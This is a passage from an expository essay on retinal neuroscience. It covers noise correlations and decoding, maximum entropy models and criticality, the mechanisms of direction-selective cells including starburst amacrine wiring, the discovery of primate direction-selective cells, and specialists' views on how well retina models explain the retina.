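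A calculation with invented numbers shows how adding a cell can make matters worse. Suppose that switching between two images changes cell A's average response by *a* = 2 units and cell B's by *b* = 1. Each cell's noise has a variance of 1, and the noise correlation is *c*. A common score for telling the images apart is the squared change in the decoder's output divided by the variance of its noise. Cell A alone scores 2² = 4. For both cells together,

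best decoder: (*a*² + *b*² − 2*cab*) / (1 − *c*²)

decoder that assumes independence: (*a*² + *b*²)² / (*a*² + *b*² + 2*cab*)

| Noise correlation *c* | Best decoder | Decoder that assumes independence | Cell A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The decoder that assumes independence adds twice A's response to B's, and so adds up their shared noise. When *c* is 0.8, the best decoder subtracts B's response from twice A's. This loses some signal but removes most of the noise in A's response, because B's response is a good guide to that noise. When *c* is 0.2, the two decoders perform almost equally well, and someone who studied only such cells would reasonably call them independent.

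A single rat retina could therefore support either side, depending on the cell type and the light level. Nirenberg and colleagues studied pairs of mouse cells in bright light, Pillow and colleagues studied macaque parasol cells, and Meister's group studied salamanders, often in darkness. Their results need not conflict, but none of them holds for the retina in general. The exact figures for the rat also depend on how well the fitted models describe the cells. The failure depends less on the models, because it occurs in much simpler simulated retinas too.

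### Shared noise can also help

The best decoder's score in the table falls and then rises as the noise correlation grows. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, found a similar pattern in a general theory of correlated neurons and in recordings. The traditional rule was that noise correlation does harm when it has the same sign as signal correlation, as it usually does for neighbouring cells of one type. For weak correlations, Mahuas and colleagues derived

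change in information ≈ (*α*/2) × *ρ*ₙ × (*ρ*ₙ − *β* *ρ*ₛ)

Here *ρ*ₙ is the noise correlation, *ρ*ₛ is the signal correlation, and *α* and *β* depend mainly on how reliable the cells are. If *β* is 1 and the signal correlation is 0.3, a noise correlation of 0.1 reduces the information, while one of 0.5 increases it. More reliable cells have a smaller *β*, so shared noise starts to increase the information at a lower noise correlation.

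Researchers recorded a nearly complete mosaic of OFF alpha cells in a rat retina while showing it three stimuli. The noise correlations were similar for all three, but their effect on the information the cells carried varied. They generally reduced the information about a flickering checkerboard and increased it for randomly moving discs. For drifting stripes, they increased the information carried by some pairs of cells and reduced it for others, depending on whether the stripes drove the two cells together or in opposition.

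Mahuas and colleagues compared the real responses with shuffled ones that lacked the shared noise, whereas Nirenberg and colleagues compared two ways of decoding the same real responses. These comparisons can give very different answers. In the table above, removing a noise correlation of 0.8 would leave the best score unchanged at 5.0, but ignoring it lowers the score by about 40%. A statement that correlations "don't matter" in the retina could refer to removing them or to ignoring them.

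The theory also suggests that shared noise could help the retina transmit fine detail. Fine detail in an image lies in the differences between neighbouring cells' responses, and noise common to those cells cancels when the brain takes the difference. Shared noise makes coarse features noisier, but the population already transmits those well. A model fitted to mouse recordings supported this prediction. It partly revives the idea that joint firing improves spatial detail, but through a different mechanism from the one Meister proposed. Ruda and colleagues looked for especially fine receptive fields in the synchronous spikes of rat cells and found no evidence of them.

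### Weak correlations between pairs, strong order in groups

An experimenter can repeat a film to separate signal from noise, but an animal never sees exactly the same scene twice. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2013) argued in *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* that the brain therefore has access only to the overall pattern of spikes and silences. On this approach, the first step is to find out which patterns occur and how often.

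That is difficult, because *N* cells have 2^*N* possible patterns in each short window of time. In 2006 Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, tackled this with a maximum entropy model. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Many sets of probabilities agree with the measured firing rates and pairwise correlations, and the model picks the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no structure that those measurements do not require. The result has the form

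*P*(*σ*₁, …, *σ*_N) = (1/*Z*) exp(Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ*σ*ᵢ*σ*ⱼ)

Each *σ*ᵢ is +1 if cell *i* fires in the window and −1 if it stays silent. The bias *h*ᵢ sets how readily the cell fires, the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ makes two cells more or less likely to agree, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two cells have *h* = −1 and *J* = 0.5. The exponential is 12.18 when both are silent, 0.61 for each of the two cases where one fires alone, and 0.22 when both fire, so *Z* is 13.62. Each cell fires in 6.1% of windows and both fire in 1.6%, more than four times the 0.37% expected if they were independent. Physicists use the same formula, called the Ising model, to describe magnets.

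The firing of two cells can be correlated even when the cells have almost no coupling with each other. In one group of salamander cells, two cells had a coupling of −0.02, but their firing had a correlation of 0.11. That correlation came entirely from the rest of the group, including a third cell to which both were strongly coupled (0.52 and 0.70).

Schneidman and colleagues recorded 40 salamander cells during natural films. Correlations between pairs were weak, with 90 per cent lying between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten of the 40 cells fired in the same 20-millisecond window several times a minute, whereas independent cells with the same firing rates would do so once in three weeks. The weak correlations had a large combined effect because nearly every pair had one. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that weak, widespread correlations seem common across many brain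 regions.

In groups of ten cells, the pairwise model captured about 90% of the correlation structure, measured as the drop in entropy compared with independent cells. It described 1,024 patterns with only 55 parameters and no separate terms for triplets or quadruplets. In a rival model, each cell responded to the film independently, with its own firing rate at every moment. That model had about 10,000 parameters but did worse in 232 of 250 groups.

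The pairwise model did not fully hold for larger groups of cells. Tkačik and colleagues, with Dario Amodei again a co-author, analysed 160 cells recorded with the denser 2012 array. In groups of 100, the model misjudged the probability of complete silence by nearly a factor of three. They corrected this by adding a term, *V*(*K*), that depends only on how many cells fire at once. The extended model also predicted correlations among triplets about twice as accurately, though they had not fitted it to triplets.

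Even a nearly complete recording sampled the cells' joint firing patterns sparsely. In groups of 120 cells, about 127,000 distinct patterns appeared, and about 118,000 of them appeared only once. Recording all the cells is not enough to measure how often each pattern occurs, so the description of the population depends on a model.

These results show that the cells' firing is far from independent, but not that joint firing carries a separate message about the image. The entropy measure counts signal and noise correlation together, and redundancy raises it just as a joint code would. Schneidman and colleagues suggested that the correlations might serve error correction, because an observer can often predict one cell's state from the others. In that case, joint firing would repeat a message to protect it from errors.

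### A critical point or a shared input

The comparison with magnets led to the bolder claim that living systems may sit at a critical point, a precise setting at which the behaviour of some physical systems changes character and small influences can have large effects. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) discussed this possibility, drawing partly on models of 40 retinal cells. Tkačik, Mora and colleagues (2014), in *Thermodynamics for a network of neurons*, then tested it on the 160-cell recording.

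They defined a pattern's "energy" as −ln(*P*/*P*₀), where *P* is its probability and *P*₀ is the probability of the most common pattern, so rarer patterns have higher energy. In most large systems, nearly all the observed patterns have about the same energy. In the retina, patterns that were ten times rarer were also ten times more numerous, over a very wide range, so no single probability was typical.

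Tkačik and colleagues also gave the model an artificial temperature *T* by raising every pattern's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. The real retina corresponds to *T* = 1. For each temperature they calculated the specific heat, which is the variance of ln *P* divided by the number of cells. As the groups grew from 20 to 120 cells, the peak in specific heat became higher and moved towards *T* = 1. Making the model's correlations stronger or weaker, with firing rates fixed, also moved the model away from the peak. They proposed that adaptation tunes the retina to this point, perhaps so that it can represent both common and very surprising events. They acknowledged that this would not be an efficient code in the usual sense.

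Nonnenmacher, Behrens and colleagues (2016), in *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations*, applied the same analysis to an untuned simulated retina. Its 316 cells were unconnected linear-nonlinear models with overlapping centre-surround receptive fields and some shared noise. As before, the specific heat rose steadily with the number of cells, and its peak moved towards *T* = 1.

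A shared input can make the specific heat grow with the number of cells. Suppose the input makes half of all moments quiet and half busy, and ln *P* averages −0.1 per cell in quiet moments and −0.3 in busy ones. For *N* cells, ln *P* is then about −0.1*N* or −0.3*N*, with a variance of 0.01*N*², so the specific heat is about 0.01*N* and grows with every cell added. For independent cells, the variance grows only in proportion to *N*, and the specific heat stays constant. Nonnenmacher and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model where all cells are alike, randomly drawing smaller groups from a large correlated population nearly always produces the signature. For weak correlations, its strength is proportional to the average correlation.

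Tkačik and colleagues had considered shared input but doubted it would suffice, because in many physical models the fluctuations must have a finely tuned size. They had also ruled out the film as the only source of correlation, since shuffling the repeated runs changed how often the whole network was silent. But the simulated cells shared noise as well as a film, so the shuffling test does not rule out this explanation. The mathematical result also removes most of the need for fine tuning. The growing peak is therefore weak evidence that the retina sits at a critical point. *Dynamical criticality in the collective activity of a population of retinal neurons* (2014) reported that rat ganglion cells are also close to a critical point when the analysis includes patterns over time, but that result also leaves open whether anything tunes them.

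Tkačik and colleagues' proposal makes a prediction that shared input alone does not. If adaptation tunes the network to the critical point, a sudden change in the kind of image should push the network away from that point, and the network should return as the cells adapt.

### Fixed couplings and changing scenes

In *Stimulus-invariant aspects of the retinal code drive discriminability of natural scenes* (2024), Hoshal, Holmes and colleagues combined the two lines of work by asking whether the couplings in a maximum entropy model help to identify an image. They showed salamander retinas five natural films, including swimming fish, flowing water and trees in the wind, at least 80 times each. In their model the bias *h*ᵢ could change at every moment of the film, so it accounted for the signal correlation, and the couplings *J*ᵢⱼ described the noise correlation.

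They fitted the model separately to each film and found similar couplings every time, although the films and the firing rates differed a good deal. When they kept only the strongest 10% of the couplings and refitted them, the model predicted the patterns of 20-cell groups almost as well as it had with all of them. Shared bipolar cells and electrical junctions with amacrine cells probably account for part of the similarity across films.

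Including the couplings helped a decoder identify more quickly which film was playing. The couplings hardly change between films, so a coupling cannot indicate whether the film shows fish or trees. It helps by changing how much weight the decoder should give a particular combination of spikes as evidence. This role is more limited than the one Meister proposed in 1995, in which each synchronous pattern carried its own visual message.

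### What the brain could read

A decoder can do some tasks very well without detecting joint patterns. Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2014), in *High accuracy decoding of dynamical motion from a large retinal population*, moved a dark bar at random across salamander and guinea pig retinas. Their decoder added a fixed waveform to its estimate of the bar's position each time a cell fired. With 140 guinea pig cells, the typical error was about 5 micrometres on the retina. In the salamander, the error at the centre of the bar's range was smaller than the spacing between cones. Several separate groups of cells could each supply an accurate estimate.

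Such a decoder needs many cells but counts each spike's contribution separately, which a downstream neuron could do by adding up its inputs. When Brackbill and colleagues reconstructed photographs from the spikes of primate retinal cells, they found that the best interpretation of one cell's spikes still depends partly on where the neighbouring cells' receptive fields lie. So "population code" can mean that cells must be read together, without implying that spikes fired together carry a message of their own.

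All the decoders in these studies were fitted to long recordings, usually with one type of stimulus, and a brain may lack these advantages. Pillow and colleagues stressed that their method measures the information available in the spikes, not whether the brain uses it. To get the full benefit, a circuit reading the rat's brisk transient cells would have to combine their signals differently in daylight and moonlight, while one reading the brisk sustained cells could stay much the same. Ruda and colleagues point out that few studies of the visual cortex have covered this range of light.

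Testing rats in dim light might show whether their brains use noise correlations. In moonlight, a decoder that accounts for these correlations gets roughly twice as much information from the brisk transient cells as one that treats the cells as independent, so a rat whose brain uses the correlations could see some faint patterns it would otherwise miss. If rats did better than the independent decoder on such patterns, their brains would have to be using either the correlations or other cell types, and the experimenter would need to silence those other types to find out which.

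## Direction-selective cells: an agreed response with a disputed mechanism

A direction-selective ganglion cell fires vigorously when something moves through its receptive field in one direction (the preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves in the opposite direction (the null direction). This input-output rule was clear by 1965, but researchers still disagree about parts of the mechanism that produces it.

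*Identification of Retinal Ganglion Cells and Their Projections Involved in Central Transmission of Information about Upward and Downward Image Motion* describes two main kinds of direction-selective cells in mice and rabbits. ON-OFF cells respond to bright and dark objects over a wide range of speeds and have four subtypes, one each for upward, downward and the two horizontal directions. ON cells respond to bright objects that move slowly and have three subtypes.

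### Two slits and a veto

In *The mechanism of directionally selective units in rabbit's retina*, Barlow and Levick (1965) recorded from ON-OFF cells in rabbits. A cell kept its preferred direction when they replaced a bright spot with a dark one, and they could not predict that direction from a map of the cell's responses to stationary spots. Neighbouring cells could prefer opposite directions, which ruled out distortions in the eye's optics as the cause.

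They then moved an edge behind a slit and narrowed the slit until the cell no longer distinguished the two directions. In ten cells, this limit was between 6 and 24 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), although a whole receptive field could be more than 4 degrees wide. The retina must therefore repeat the mechanism a dozen or more times within one field.

Each small region has to detect the order in which light reaches neighbouring points. Barlow and Levick compared two ways of doing this. Suppose the preferred direction runs from point A to point B, an object takes 50 milliseconds to travel between them, and each point's signal lasts 20 milliseconds. In a veto circuit, A's signal excites the output immediately, while B's signal is delayed by 50 milliseconds and blocks A's signal if the two coincide. In a conjunction circuit, B's signal arrives immediately, A's is delayed by 50 milliseconds,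 and the output fires only if the two coincide.

| | Preferred: A at 0 ms, B at 50 ms | Null: B at 0 ms, A at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: excitation from A | 0–20 ms | 50–70 ms |
| Veto: inhibition from B | 100–120 ms | 50–70 ms |
| Veto: output | Fires | Silent |
| Conjunction: excitation from B | 50–70 ms | 0–20 ms |
| Conjunction: delayed excitation from A | 50–70 ms | 100–120 ms |
| Conjunction: output | Fires | Silent |

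At this speed the two circuits have the same output. If the object slows down and takes 200 milliseconds, the veto circuit fires for motion in both directions, because the inhibition ends before A's signal arrives. The conjunction circuit doesn't fire for motion in either direction.

Real cells behaved more like the veto circuit. A spot moving at about 0.7 degrees per second instead of 5 evoked extra spikes even in the null direction. When a spot moving in the null direction paused inside the receptive field, the cell fired as the spot started moving again, as if the inhibition had faded during the pause. The cells also responded to a single flashing spot, which the simplest conjunction circuit would not respond to.

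Barlow and Levick's most direct test used two thin slits of light that they could switch on in either order. For one cell, the average numbers of spikes when the slits came on were:

| Distance between slits (minutes of arc) | Sum of responses to each slit alone | Null order | Preferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 17 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 13.9 |
| 34 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 66 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

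When the slits were 17 minutes of arc apart, they evoked 5.1 and 3.2 spikes alone, but only 1.6 in total when shown one after the other in the null direction. Two excitatory signals cannot add up to less than either of them, so one slit must have suppressed the response to the other. Barlow and Levick concluded that the retina detects direction mainly by inhibition.

### What the spikes could not settle

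The same table contains evidence of facilitation as well as inhibition. At a separation of 17 minutes of arc, the cell fired 5.6 more spikes than the sum in the preferred order and 6.7 fewer in the null order. Barlow and Levick thought the excess was less important than the shortfall, but at this separation the two are nearly the same size.

An ordinary spike threshold can also produce the excess, without a conjunction circuit. Suppose that each slit gives the cell 3 units of excitation and that the cell fires one spike for every unit above a threshold of 1. Each slit alone produces 2 spikes, for a sum of 4. If their excitation overlaps, the cell receives 6 units and fires 5 spikes. The spike count alone cannot show whether the extra spike came from the threshold or from a conjunction circuit.

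It was even harder to tell from spikes where the inhibition acts. Barlow and Levick guessed that horizontal cells inhibit bipolar cells, so that the ganglion cell collects only signals that are already directional. They called this provisional and mentioned other possible sites, such as the bipolar endings and the branches of the ganglion cell. Three invented circuits show why the choice was open. Each pair of numbers gives the preferred direction first, then the null direction.

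| Circuit | Excitation reaching the ganglion cell | Inhibition reaching the ganglion cell | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition acts earlier, on bipolar cells | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Inhibition is equal in both directions but arrives late in the preferred one | 10, 10 | 10 (too late), 10 | 10, 0 |
| Inhibition is itself directional | 10, 10 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

Recording every ganglion cell in the patch would give the last column many times over. A different stimulus might distinguish some versions of these circuits, as slow motion distinguished the simple veto from the simple conjunction, but a theorist can usually adjust delays and thresholds to fit the new spikes too. Physiologists had to measure the ganglion cell's inputs to obtain the middle columns.

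They did this by sealing a glass pipette onto the cell and holding its voltage fixed. Inhibition passes almost no current at about −75 millivolts, so holding the cell there isolates excitation. Holding it at 0 millivolts, where excitation passes almost no current, isolates inhibition. According to *New directions in retinal research*, such recordings added to the earlier spike recordings by showing that the inhibition acts directly on the ganglion cell and is already directional when it arrives. This arrangement is the third circuit in the table, and it turned researchers' attention to the cells that supply the inhibition.

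### Destroying starburst cells, with opposite results

The main candidate was the starburst amacrine cell, named for the thin branches that radiate evenly from its body. It makes many synapses onto direction-selective ganglion cells and releases the transmitters GABA, which inhibits them, and acetylcholine, which excites them.

He and Masland (1997), in *Retinal direction selectivity after targeted laser-ablation of starburst amacrine cells*, labelled starburst cells in living retinas and killed them with a laser while recording from a direction-selective ganglion cell. If starburst cells on one side supplied the veto, killing them should have changed the ganglion cell's responses to the two directions by different amounts, but it did not. Starburst cells seemed to strengthen responses to movement in general, and He and Masland concluded that direction selectivity "probably lies with another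 type of amacrine cell".

In 2001 Yoshida and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a toxin that targeted starburst cells in mice. The ganglion cells lost their direction selectivity, and the animals lost the optokinetic reflex, the automatic eye movement that follows a moving scene. According to *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity in a model of the primate starburst amacrine cell*, killing starburst cells in rabbits has the same effects, so a difference between species does not explain the conflict. The extent of the damage may explain it instead. Starburst cells overlap heavily, so if the laser left enough of them alive, they could have kept supplying the inhibition.

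Even a clean ablation shows only that the ganglion cell's selectivity depends on starburst cells. The starburst cells might compute direction themselves, or they might provide general support that another cell needs to compute it. Distinguishing these possibilities required recording from the starburst cells.

Euler, Detwiler and Denk (2002), in *Directionally selective calcium signals in dendrites of starburst amacrine cells*, used a microscope to measure calcium inside individual branches of these cells. Calcium rises when a branch is active, and it rose more when the stimulus moved outwards, from the cell body towards the tip of the branch, than when it moved inwards. The voltage at the cell body was not directional, so recording from the body of every starburst cell in the retina would still have missed the signal. Each branch works as a separate unit, so one starburst cell computes several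 directions at once.

This also explains how a symmetrical cell can supply one-sided inhibition. A branch that points left responds to leftward motion. If it connects to ganglion cells that prefer rightward motion, it will inhibit them when they should be silent. The scheme works only if the connections are selective.

Paired recordings had shown that starburst cells inhibited a ganglion cell from its null side, where an object moving in the null direction first enters the receptive field, but not from the other side. In 2011, Kevin Briggman, Moritz Helmstaedter and Winfried Denk looked for the connections themselves. They used calcium imaging to learn which direction each ganglion cell preferred, then traced the same cells through a stack of electron microscope images. *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system* reports that about 90% of the large contacts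 that starburst branches made on these ganglion cells came from starburst cells on the null side, compared with the about half expected if the wiring ignored direction.

The wiring diagram would have meant much less without the calcium imaging, which established which side of each cell was the null side. Stimulating a starburst cell on any side of the ganglion cell produces excitation through acetylcholine, and it is still unclear how such asymmetric wiring produces even excitation.

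Excitation that is equally strong for every direction of motion may still help to detect direction. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, altered mouse retinas so that starburst branches no longer distinguished outward from inward motion. The ganglion cells remained direction-selective, which Hanson and colleagues traced to timing. An object moving in the preferred direction reaches starburst cells that only excite the ganglion cell before it reaches those that also inhibit it, so the ganglion cell has time to fire before inhibition starts. When the object moves in the null direction, inhibition and excitation start together. This mechanism is close to Barlow and Levick's veto, and it works alongside the directional inhibition that replaced the veto as an explanation.

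### Why a starburst branch responds to outward motion

After researchers traced the inhibition to starburst branches, they still had to explain how the branches themselves become direction-selective. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off Pathways for Retinal Motion Computation* sorts the proposed explanations by whether they rely on excitation or inhibition, and by whether they rely on the branch's electrical properties or its connections.

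Jinseop Kim and colleagues based one of these proposals on their 2014 reconstruction of OFF starburst cells and the bipolar cells that touch them. Bipolar types with slow, sustained responses tended to contact a starburst branch near the cell body, and types with fast, brief responses tended to contact it farther out. Suppose the near input arrives 100 milliseconds after the light changes, the far input arrives 50 milliseconds after, and an object takes 50 milliseconds to travel between them.

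| Motion | Near input arrives | Far input arrives | Largest combined input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outwards (near point at 0 ms, far point at 50 ms) | 100 ms | 100 ms | 2 |
| Inwards (far point at 0 ms, near point at 50 ms) | 150 ms | 50 ms | 1 |

A branch with a threshold of 1.5 would release transmitter only for outward motion. This is delayed excitation, which Barlow and Levick had rejected for the ganglion cell, but here it operates one cell earlier. If the proposal is right, the retina uses a conjunction of inputs to produce the signal that then vetoes the ganglion cell's response.

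The two schemes can operate in the same cell. *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* compares the response to one step of a moving stimulus with the response to that step alone. It reports that the fly's T4 cells, the first in one of its motion pathways to show direction selectivity, both amplify responses to motion in the preferred direction and suppress responses to motion in the null direction. Using both makes the signal less vulnerable to noise.

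Kim's reconstruction showed where cells touched, but cells can touch without forming a synapse. *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* describes a later reconstruction that identified synaptic inputs. It found a similar arrangement in the ON pathway, with inputs from type 7 bipolar cells near the starburst cell body and inputs from type 5 cells farther out. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022) measured the glutamate that bipolar cells release, and their results in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity* supported the idea.

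Other wiring data made the idea harder to apply. Huayu Ding and colleagues reported in 2016 that in mice the inputs to a starburst branch lie only on its inner part. Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells*, placed them in the inner two-thirds. The slow and fast inputs are therefore closer together, so a given difference in delay suits slower motion. Ding and colleagues also found that inhibitory inputs are arranged differently on the starburst branches of mice and rabbits. Their model suggested that the mouse's arrangement suits its smaller eye, where the image of a moving object crosses the retina more slowly. A mechanism found in one species may therefore not apply to the other, even though both have cells with much the same input-output rule.

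The branch may not need differently timed inputs. Hausselt, Euler and colleagues (2007) argued that each branch's own electrical properties favour outward motion. Oesch and Taylor (2010), in *Tetrodotoxin-Resistant Sodium Channels Contribute to Directional Responses in Starburst Amacrine Cells*, compared this idea with the idea that starburst cells inhibit each other. The cells' excitatory currents remained directional when a drug blocked GABA receptors. Stimuli that produced strong directional signals in ganglion cells caused no significant inhibition in the starburst cells, which counts against mutual inhibition as the source of this directionality.

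But inhibition can matter under other conditions. Chen, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulus-dependent recruitment of lateral inhibition underlies retinal direction selectivity*, genetically removed inhibition onto mouse starburst cells. The ON pathway could still detect the direction of an object on a plain background, but it needed the inhibition when the background was noisy. The OFF pathway needed inhibition from other amacrine cells to work at its best. Tests of only the ON pathway with plain backgrounds would have led to the conclusion that the inhibition did not contribute to direction selectivity.

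### The dispute in 2026

Researchers no longer dispute the central role of starburst cells. *The functional organization of excitation and inhibition in the dendrites of mouse direction-selective ganglion cells* treats it as well established that the directional inhibition comes from the outer parts of starburst branches. In *Differential Expression Analysis Identifies Candidate Synaptogenic Molecules*, Tworig, Morrie and colleagues (2024) assumed the selective wiring and looked for the molecules that guide it. Researchers still disagree about how much each proposed mechanism contributes to a branch's preference for outward motion, and whether the ganglion cell's excitation is directional as well as its inhibition.

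Recordings through a pipette had suggested that bipolar cells excite the ganglion cell more strongly during preferred motion. But a pipette at the cell body controls the voltage poorly in distant branches. Inhibition there can divert excitatory current before it reaches the pipette, and inhibition is strongest during null motion. Excitation might therefore seem weaker in that direction even if the bipolar cells released the same amount of transmitter in both. *Spatiotemporally Asymmetric Excitation Supports Mammalian Retinal Motion Sensitivity* notes that imaging of the transmitter and bipolar endings favoured this explanation, because individual inputs showed no preference for direction.

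Researchers still disagreed about the mechanism after the imaging. Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, review more recent evidence that some endings of type 2 and type 7 bipolar cells do vary their transmitter release with the direction of motion, with help from starburst cells and wide-reaching amacrine cells. They also cite an experiment in which some ganglion cells remained direction-selective after researchers removed the directional tuning of the inhibition those cells receive.

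Their own experiment gave ganglion cells artificial inputs. A computer read the voltage of a mouse ganglion cell 40,000 times a second and injected the current that real synapses would have supplied:

current = *G*ₑ × (*V* − 0) + *G*ᵢ × (*V* + 75)

Here *V* is the cell's voltage in millivolts, and *G*ₑ and *G*ᵢ measure how many excitatory and inhibitory channels are open. Setting the current to zero gives the voltage the synapses push the cell towards. If *G*ₑ and *G*ᵢ are equal, this is −37.5 millivolts, high enough for most neurons to fire. If *G*ᵢ is four times *G*ₑ, it is −60 millivolts, usually too low. So a modest change in the balance can silence a cell that still receives excitation.

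Huang and colleagues copied the inputs from published recordings of direction-selective rabbit cells, in which inhibition peaked about half a second later for preferred than for null motion. They injected these inputs into ganglion cells of other or unidentified types. The cells fired for the "preferred" inputs and stayed silent for the "null" ones, so inputs of this kind are enough to make an ordinary ganglion cell direction-selective. When the researchers varied the inputs, the sharpest tuning required both excitation and inhibition to differ between directions.

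This shows what directional excitation would achieve, but not that bipolar cells provide it. The experimenters supplied the excitation themselves and copied it from pipette recordings, whose accuracy is in question.

### The primate cells that large recordings missed

For decades, nobody had found direction-selective cells in monkey retinas, so textbooks could say that monkeys compute the direction of motion in the cortex. Researchers had looked for such cells, and by the 2010s they were recording from hundreds of monkey ganglion cells at once.

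In *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, Kim, Peterson and colleagues (2022) first studied the anatomy of ganglion cells. They injected a tracer into visual areas of macaque brains, and it travelled back along the optic nerve into the cells. Bright light then spread the tracer through each cell and revealed its shape. They sorted the cells into 19 types that together made up about 97% of all ganglion cells, though most of the types were rare.

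One of the rare types had two layers of curving branches, like the ON-OFF direction-selective cells of rabbits. Kim and colleagues aimed electrodes at 26 of these cells and showed them moving bars. They scored each cell with the usual index:

direction selectivity index = (preferred response − null response) / (preferred response + null response)

The average was 0.82, or about ten spikes in the preferred direction for every one in the null direction. They also noticed rare cells with a single layer of branches but did not record from them. These cells seemed to include at least three subtypes.

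In *An ON-type direction-selective ganglion cell in primate retina*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) found that primates also have direction-selective ganglion cells. They searched existing gene expression data for ganglion cells with the receptors that the direction-selective circuit needs in other mammals. Most primate ganglion cells have far fewer inhibitory receptors in the fovea than elsewhere, but two unexplained types had similar levels in both places. The team chose the more promising type and found a pair of proteins that identified it. They then imaged calcium in macaque retinas while bars moved in eight directions, and stained the tissue afterwards to check which cells they had imaged.

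The study identified 16 cells from six retinas. Their average tuning was clearly stronger than that of 140 other cells in the same images. A drug that blocks GABA receptors reduced the direction selectivity index from 0.49 to about zero in the six cells tested, as expected if starburst cells supply the inhibition. Stained human retinas contained cells of the matching type, about 0.9% of all ganglion cells, but no one recorded their responses in this study.

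Both teams attribute the long delay to the cells' rarity. In the macaque retina, the ON cells make up about 2.5% of ganglion cells and the ON-OFF cells about 1.5%, whereas the four ON-OFF subtypes of other mammals together make up about 12%. A recording of 300 macaque cells that sampled every type in proportion to its abundance would include seven or eight of the ON cells, perhaps two or three of each subtype. Two or three cells are too few to show the mosaic by which researchers usually recognize a type.

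Rarity alone is unlikely to explain why these cells were missed. Wang and colleagues counted 31 ON cells per square millimetre in the peripheral retina, so about 60 would lie under the 512-electrode array used in many monkey studies. The usual stimuli may have helped to hide them. Random flicker and flashed photographs contain no steady motion, and the ON cells responded best at only about 1 degree per second. An ON-OFF cell that responds equally to light and dark could also go undetected in a spike-triggered average. Expectations probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues note that the abundance of midget and parasol cells had encouraged the belief that primates leave most computation to the cortex.

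Their search succeeded partly because it began with a mechanism. Decades of work on rabbits and mice had shown which receptors a direction-selective cell would need, and that knowledge led them to a cell type that large recordings had not identified. Acceptance has been uneven. *In Vitro retinal ganglion cell differentiation and enrichment under the scope* treats the ON cell as established, while *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* still calls the existence of direction-selective cells in primates controversial.

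Macaque starburst cells also complicate the dispute over mechanism. Kim and colleagues found that these cells have a strong surround that comes from bipolar cells and does not depend on GABA. This surround is critical to the cells' preference for outward motion, so findings in mice and rabbits may not fully explain the primate circuit.

The role of the primate cells is less certain than their response. In other mammals, ON direction-selective cells drive the optokinetic reflex, and in monkeys the brainstem areas that control this reflex receive fibres from both the retina and the cortex. Wang and colleagues propose that the retinal fibres come from these cells. Consistent with this, people with mutations in the gene *FRMD7* lose the horizontal reflex, and mice with mutations in the same gene lack ganglion cells tuned to horizontal motion. Retinal direction signals can also contribute to vision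 beyond reflexes. Rasmussen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *A segregated cortical stream for retinal direction selectivity*, disrupted these signals in mice and found fewer direction-selective cells of one kind in a higher visual area. Silencing a monkey's ON direction-selective cells while leaving its cortex intact would show how much of the optokinetic reflex depends on them.

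## Whether a model that predicts the spikes explains the retina

In 2019 and 2020, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy interviewed three retina specialists while studying how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Their views on how well the retina is understood differed sharply. Markus Meister considered its computations "fairly well-understood" and estimated that models explain about 80% of the variance in responses to natural scenes, according to *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*. E.J. Chichilnisky's laboratory had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells, roughly half as many as one retina contains, but he thought "we are not that close" to reproducing the retina's neural code, according to *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*.

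Meister and Chichilnisky were both mainly judging the input-output rule, but by different standards. Meister considered how accurate compact models are on average. Chichilnisky wanted a model that gets every spike right in every condition, for all the cell types and with the correlations between cells. There are so many possible images that nobody can be sure what a model has missed. Chichilnisky's laboratory is also building an artificial retina, which would have to send the brain suitable spikes whatever its owner looked at. Meister thought the obstacle to such implants had been connecting electrodes to the right nerve fibres one by one, rather than computing the spikes.

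In the lecture abstract *The Standard Model of the Retina*, Meister made a broader claim, describing a consensus that links molecules, cells, circuits and perception, together with a theory of why the retina processes images as it does, and calling major revisions increasingly unlikely. Such a consensus would settle the mechanism and role as well as the rule, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the open disputes about how starburst branches detect direction and what the redundancy of parasol cells is for. Chichilnisky distinguished more sharply between the rule and the mechanism, speculating that an adequate model is possible but may at first have to be a neural network that nobody understands.

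Stephen Baccus, the third specialist, described a field split into camps that have little contact, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020*. One camp predicts responses from images and cares about what the signals mean. Another fits statistical models to firing patterns, as in the work on joint firing, and takes no position on meaning or biophysics. The third simulates biophysical mechanisms and largely ignores meaning. A model that one camp considers successful therefore may not count as a success in another.

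### What a score of 80% means

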